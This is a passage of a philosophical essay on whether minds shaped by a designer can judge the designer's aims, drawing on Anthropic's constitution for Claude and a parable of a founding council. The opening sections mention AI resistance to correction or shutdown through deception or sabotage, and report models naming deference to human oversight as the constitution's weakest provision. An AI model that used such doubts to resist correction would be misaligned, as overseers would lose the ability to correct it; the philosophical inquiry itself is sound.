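Anthropic gives some weight to disagreement. It asks current models for feedback and wants to know if Claude objects to the document, to the kind of help the company wants, or to working for the company at all. Anthropic says such objections could lead it to change its approach, but it would have to balance any changes against its commercial strategy and wider position. It does not want Claude's acceptance of human oversight to depend on whether Claude agrees with the company's reasons. Claude may object and refuse to take part in projects it finds abhorrent, but should not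 use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown.

Anthropic has also asked its models what they think of the constitution. According to its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave four models the full text and collected 25 answers from each model to every question. When asked whether it endorsed the constitution, Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence all 25 times. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently said yes, but only after reasoning through tensions in the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 16 per cent.

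Mythos Preview also pointed out in every answer that it is circular to ask a model to evaluate the document it was trained on, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 25. Both were right, but recognising the circularity does not remove it. Like the opinions of the guru's followers, 25 answers from one model are not independent of one another. The differences between the models suggest that Anthropic's training does not always produce approval, but they don't show which model judged the document best.

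Criticism from the models looks like better evidence of the company's aims, because a company seeking approval would have reason to train it out, or at least not publish it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 which provision of the constitution was weakest, they most often chose the requirement to defer to human oversight, which the company ranks above Claude's other values. However, the constitution discusses the difficulties with this requirement, so the models may have been repeating criticisms they had just read.

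Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests a commitment that would produce more useful evidence. He wants Anthropic to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. Such announcements could embarrass Anthropic, so a company seeking approval would be reluctant to promise them. The most informative announcements would concern cases where a model had objected to something profitable, because they would show what Anthropic did when its stated aims conflicted with its interests.

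## Judging whether the aim was good without using the instilled values

Suppose the descendants find out that the council wanted a community whose people would still be cooperative and content long after its founders had died. They then have to decide whether this was a good aim. They can't rely on how good it seems to them, because the council bred and taught them to see it as good.

### The Cartesian circle

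Descartes faced a similar difficulty about reason. In the *Meditations* he wonders whether his maker gave him a mind that goes wrong even about things that seem completely evident, such as two and three making five. He argues from premises he perceives clearly and distinctly that a perfect God made him. Such a God, he argues, would not let him be wrong about anything he perceives that way. God does let people make other mistakes, but Descartes says they are to blame for those because they chose to judge before they saw the matter clearly. When they do see it clearly they can't help agreeing, so any mistake then would be God's fault.

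Critics call this the Cartesian circle, because Descartes seems to need his conclusion before he can trust his premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, most specialists deny that he reasoned in such an obvious circle, but they disagree about how he avoided it. Each of their defences would allow the descendants something different.

Some scholars think Descartes's doubt never applies to certain truths, including the premises of the argument for God. They have to explain why it applies to "two and three make five" but not to the much less obvious principle that a cause contains at least as much reality as its effect. The descendants have an easier task, because Descartes imagined a deceiver who could tamper with any belief, whereas the council had limited powers and left records of what it taught. If the council's lessons never dealt with fairness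 in trade, the descendants have some reason to think it didn't shape their views about trade, and they may use those views to judge it.

Other scholars think the doubt covers everything, but that nobody can doubt a thing while perceiving it clearly. On this reading, Descartes cannot help accepting his premises, so he doesn't have to assume that clear perception is reliable. But once he stops thinking about the argument, he remembers only that it seemed conclusive, and the doubt returns. A descendant might likewise feel certain that contentment is good while she thinks about it, and be unsure an hour later. Her certainty doesn't help her much, since a skilful council would have produced it whether or not contentment was good.

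Lex Newman and Alan Nelson suggest that Descartes ends the doubt through practice. After enough meditation, God's existence becomes as evident as the fact that two is even, and the idea of a deceiving creator stops making sense. This could work only for a being that is perfect by definition. The idea of a founding council doesn't rule out mistakes, so descendants who could not imagine that theirs had made one should be suspicious of their lessons. Thomas Lennon raises a related worry that, on some readings, a pill could produce the certainty Descartes wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Descartes wanted people to understand why something must be so, not just to be unable to doubt it. But a good enough pill might also make people feel that they understood.

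In 1970 Harry Frankfurt proposed that Descartes was trying to show only that reason, properly used, gives no grounds for distrusting reason. Frankfurt later withdrew this reading because Descartes says plainly that truth is agreement with reality. The descendants can still use the idea as a test, by asking whether the values they learned from the council give them grounds for distrusting the council. Passing would prove little, since a consistent set of false values could also pass, but failing would be more serious.

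### Asking someone who knows better

The descendants might consult somebody who understands morality better than they do, but they would have trouble recognising such a person. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Nobody can check moral advice by observation, the way they can check a predicted eclipse. Only people who understand morality well enough not to need an expert could judge the advice.

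Sarah McGrath has argued that we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. Cholbi holds in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that nobody can be a moral expert without knowing moral theory. If Cholbi is right, the descendants would have to assess a candidate expert's moral theory as well as their advice.

McGrath does not rule out moral experts. She told Pierson and Gibert, in the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, that deferring to one is no worse in principle than deferring to a physicist. It seems odd only when the person deferring has all the facts and no reason to doubt their own judgement. Her example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife says it is wrong. But if you are in a quarrel, it is sensible to ask a passing stranger which of you is being unfair,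 because your own stake affects your judgement. The descendants are in a similar position. They need somebody whose judgement the council did not affect, but that person need not be a moral expert.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* helps to show how far the descendants should defer to the outsider. When two people know the same facts and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, neither has good reason to abandon their own view entirely for the other's. But a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student can reasonably let a colleague decide the student's grade. The descendants are like the angry teacher when they judge contentment, but they may be the outsider's equals on subjects that the council left alone.

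People can also detect bias without first knowing the moral truth. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses people who opposed slavery while it was legal. They had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgement, as McGrath herself came to accept. Nobody had independently checked that money distorts moral judgement in particular, but people knew it distorts judgement about many other things.

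In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu proposes a more systematic version. Researchers would sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs, measure what proportion of the beliefs each produces are true, and use the results to estimate how likely particular moral beliefs are to be true. The descendants could begin with what they learned by reciting the council's lessons. Claims that served the council's purposes, such as that people in other towns were miserable, would be a fairer comparison for the recited values than claims about rivers and crops, which the council had no motive to misdescribe. If 90 of 100 claims about rivers and crops were true, but only 40 of 100 claims that served the council's purposes were, the descendants should be much less confident about deference.

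Another possible check is how people's lives go after they take someone's advice. If they usually do better and nothing else has changed, the adviser probably knows something. The descendants would need only simple judgements about what makes a life better, such as that hunger and loneliness are bad. They should not rely on how satisfied people say they are, though, because the council bred for even tempers. A woman whose neighbours cheat her out of her grain may say that all is well, so her empty store is better evidence than her word.

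### Values older than the council

The descendants could learn what the council changed by comparing their values with laws, letters and songs from before the settlement. If the old laws let anyone bring a complaint against a neighbour, and the old songs honoured people who did, their dislike of complaining probably came from the council. The comparison can't show whether the change was an improvement, since the same songs may also honour revenge. The council may also have decided which songs to keep.

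McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, adds that people who trust inherited values must assume that their ancestors were right about morality when they chose what to pass on. Evolution shaped those ancestors too. Ideas can also spread and last for reasons unrelated to their truth, so a value's age is weak evidence that it is true. For instance, people who believe that contraception is wrong may have more children, and so more people to teach.

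This objection is strong against using old values to answer Street's argument, which is about evolution, but it is weaker here. The descendants want to know whether the council made their judgement worse. Values that the council did not alter can help them find out, even if evolution had already distorted those values.

### Values the council had no reason to distort

Old values may be hard to recover, but the council may have overlooked some present ones. Russ Shafer-Landau makes a similar proposal about evolution. If debunkers can tell which moral beliefs selection shaped by asking which ones were advantageous, then people can find beliefs it did not shape by looking for ones that gave no advantage. One candidate is the belief that all people have equal moral value. People could use such beliefs to test the others.

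McKay objects that those beliefs must have come from somewhere. Selection also spread accurate abilities such as eyesight. He therefore thinks that moral intuitions are unlikely to be accurate, whether or not selection shaped them.

The dilemma does not fully apply to a designer. Grandparents, neighbours, experience and other influences still shaped the values the council left alone. Suppose the lessons never mentioned trade, and the descendants believe that a buyer should know what she is buying. That belief is probably about as reliable as it would have been without the council. It also gives them a reason to object to the council's aim, since some people in the settlement are content only because they don't know that their neighbours cheat them.

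Designers can affect beliefs they had no motive to influence. In one version of Koon's story about a man called Marcus, surgeons put a microchip in his brain only to monitor him, but it accidentally gives him beliefs about an obscure scientific subject. Marcus should stop trusting those beliefs even though nobody was trying to mislead him. The council had no views about trade, but by breeding for even tempers it may likewise have made its descendants slower to notice unfair trading.

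### What outsiders can notice

A visitor may notice something nobody in the settlement would remark on, such as a farmer thanking the man who has just cheated him. Outsiders can detect errors specific to the settlement, but not errors they share with it. Outsiders also have their own interests. A town that sells tools to the settlement, for example, may be glad that its customers rarely complain. Agreement among several populations with different designers would be better evidence than agreement within any one of them.

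Counting opinions would be a poor way to use outsiders. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll said it was wrong. If he treated everyone's moral judgement as equal to his own, he writes, he would have to change his mind and become highly confident of the opposite view.

Counting dead people's opinions too may make the results worse, since Killoren suggests that most people in history may have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, partly because the surviving records mostly come from the powerful. He also points out that people who defended American slavery relied on false beliefs about race. The descendants should therefore ask outsiders for their reasons. They can check whether the farmer thanked the cheat, but a visitor's general dislike of the place gives them little to check.

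### Consistency among the instilled values

Koon observes that even someone who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes tell that a person is unreliable about it, because the person's judgements contradict each other. Suppose the council teaches that anyone may refuse a harmful order, and that nobody may refuse an order that belongs to the plan. If the plan contains a harmful order, the two lessons can't both be true, whatever morality requires. If ten lessons form five contradictory pairs, at most five of the ten are true.

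Checking for consistency doesn't show which lesson in each pair is false, and it can't detect errors that fit together. Sherman accepts Killoren's point that most defences of slavery could probably be made logically consistent. Also, not every conflict is a contradiction. Cooperation may give the cheated woman a reason to speak up, while contentment gives her a reason to keep quiet. Both values can still be good, just as rest and exercise are both good even though no one can do both at once. To decide between them, she has to judge which matters more in her situation, and the council may have shaped that judgement too.

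### Whether reflection is independent

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks that reflection can free people from influences like these. He accepts that evolution supplied the raw materials of moral thought, but thinks people can train themselves to recognise the reasons that make acts right or wrong. On his account, we recognise that the Taliban's treatment of girls is cruel and unjust, and that is why we believe it is wrong. A full explanation of the belief has to mention those reasons, so evolution alone cannot fully explain it.

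McKay agrees that reflection changes people's moral beliefs, but takes up Street's objection that reflection starts from ideas evolution shaped, since nobody can think about whether an act is wrong without some prior idea of what makes acts wrong. FitzPatrick suggests that emotional experience can put people in touch with moral facts, and that training can improve their emotions. McKay replies that emotions also evolved, and that people would need moral judgement to know which training was right.

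McKay compares moral reflection to the work of a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Careful thought will not make the data accurate, though the scientist may be able to correct it using knowledge from another source. McKay thinks we have no such source for morality. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay answers that it assumes only that the starting points are probably misleading, which is a reason to distrust whatever people conclude from them.

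McKay is right that reflection needs starting points, but whether it can improve bad ones depends on what is wrong with them. If ten people measure a field carelessly, some figures will be too high and others too low, and the average may be close to the truth. If all ten use a nine-metre rope marked as ten metres, averaging will not remove the error. Reflection is good at finding scattered mistakes, such as a prejudice that conflicts with most of what a person believes. It can't detect a mistake that affects all her starting points in the same way, and a council that gave every child the same lessons could easily have caused one.

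If the council shaped only some of their values, however, the descendants can use the others to judge its aim. On reflection, a descendant might connect fairness in trade with contentment for the first time, and realise that she objects to contentment that depends on people not noticing fraud. She would then be using her value of fairness, which the council left alone, to correct the value it instilled.

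Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer another starting point. They think some moral claims, such as "cruelty is wrong", are true because of the concepts they contain, so anyone who understands the words can know them. McKay replies that you can learn from the meaning of "mermaid" that mermaids have tails, but not that there are any. Likewise, if an act has to be wrong to count as cruel, you can know that cruelty is wrong without knowing whether any particular act is cruel. The descendants would still have to decide whether it is cruel to teach people not to resent those who cheat them.

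### When instilled values condemn their source

Koon imagines an astrologer who is told that the planets have no way of influencing people's lives. The astrologer replies that she has seen in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable. Her reply is worthless, because a useless method can easily yield the result that it is reliable. But suppose she had read the stars by her own rules and found that her horoscopes were unreliable. She should accept that result if the rules work, and if they don't, her horoscopes are unreliable anyway.

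The descendants can reason in the same way. Suppose the council taught that people who cooperate never make important decisions for one another without asking, but chose which couples would have children without asking them. If the lesson is true, the council acted wrongly, and if it is false, the council taught a falsehood. The descendants can therefore know that the council did not both act well and teach the truth about this, without deciding whether the lesson is true. They could learn less from a lesson that praised the council. If that lesson was true, the council acted well, but if it was false, the council may have acted well or badly.

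An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 10 of every 100 councils with bad aims leave lessons that condemn those aims, because the other 90 notice the danger and remove such lessons. Suppose also that 1 of every 100 councils with good aims leaves condemning lessons by mistake, and that all the remaining councils leave lessons that praise their aims. A descendant starts out thinking that her council's aim was equally likely to be good or bad. If her lessons condemn the aim, she should be about 91 per cent confident that it was bad, since 10 of the 11 councils with such lessons had bad aims. If her lessons praise the aim, she should be only about 52 per cent confident that it was good, since 99 of the 189 councils with such lessons had good aims.

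The asymmetry disappears if councils with bad aims are more careful. If only 1 in 100 of them left such lessons, she would learn nothing from condemnation. She would also learn little from it if the council had taught children to find fault with everybody, since those children would condemn any founders.

A council can also use bad methods to pursue a good aim, so the lesson about asking people counts against the breeding but not necessarily against the aim. A lesson counts against the aim only if it conflicts with lasting cooperation or contentment. Suppose the council taught that people who cooperate must warn one another about cheats. A community too contented to give such warnings would fall short of the council's own idea of cooperation. The council would then have been wrong about cooperation or wrong to want that much contentment.

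### Whether full independence is a fair demand

None of these standards is fully independent of what has shaped the descendants, but the ways people check their memories also rely on memory. To look up a birthday in your diary, you have to remember that the diary is yours and what its words mean.

As Vavova notes, a demand for proof that assumes nothing in dispute would count against all our beliefs, wherever they came from. It would therefore be unfair to ask the descendants to prove from a completely neutral position that the council's aim was good, since no community, designed or not, could do that for its own aims.

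But the descendants can't treat contentment as most people treat their memories, because an archive shows that somebody deliberately influenced what they think of it. The independence requirement that Koon defends is fairer. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning can still use what she knows about psychology, and the descendants can likewise use whatever the council didn't influence. Their evidence has to be independent of the council, but it doesn't have to be independent of evolution, their grandparents and every other influence.

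People who studied how their senses evolved could have found a reason to distrust them, but did not. The descendants, however, may find a reason to distrust their approval of contentment when they read the archive, for instance if the minutes show that the council wanted fewer complaints.

How well they can judge the aim depends on how many of their values the council shaped. If it shaped only the three it listed, they can judge the aim by their views on honesty, fairness and suffering. They might conclude that lasting cooperation is a good aim as long as people can refuse to take part in harmful projects, and that contentment is good only for people whose lives are going well. If the council shaped all their values, they would have none of their own to judge the aim by. They could still look for contradictions and listen to outsiders, but they would weigh what outsiders said using values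 the council gave them.
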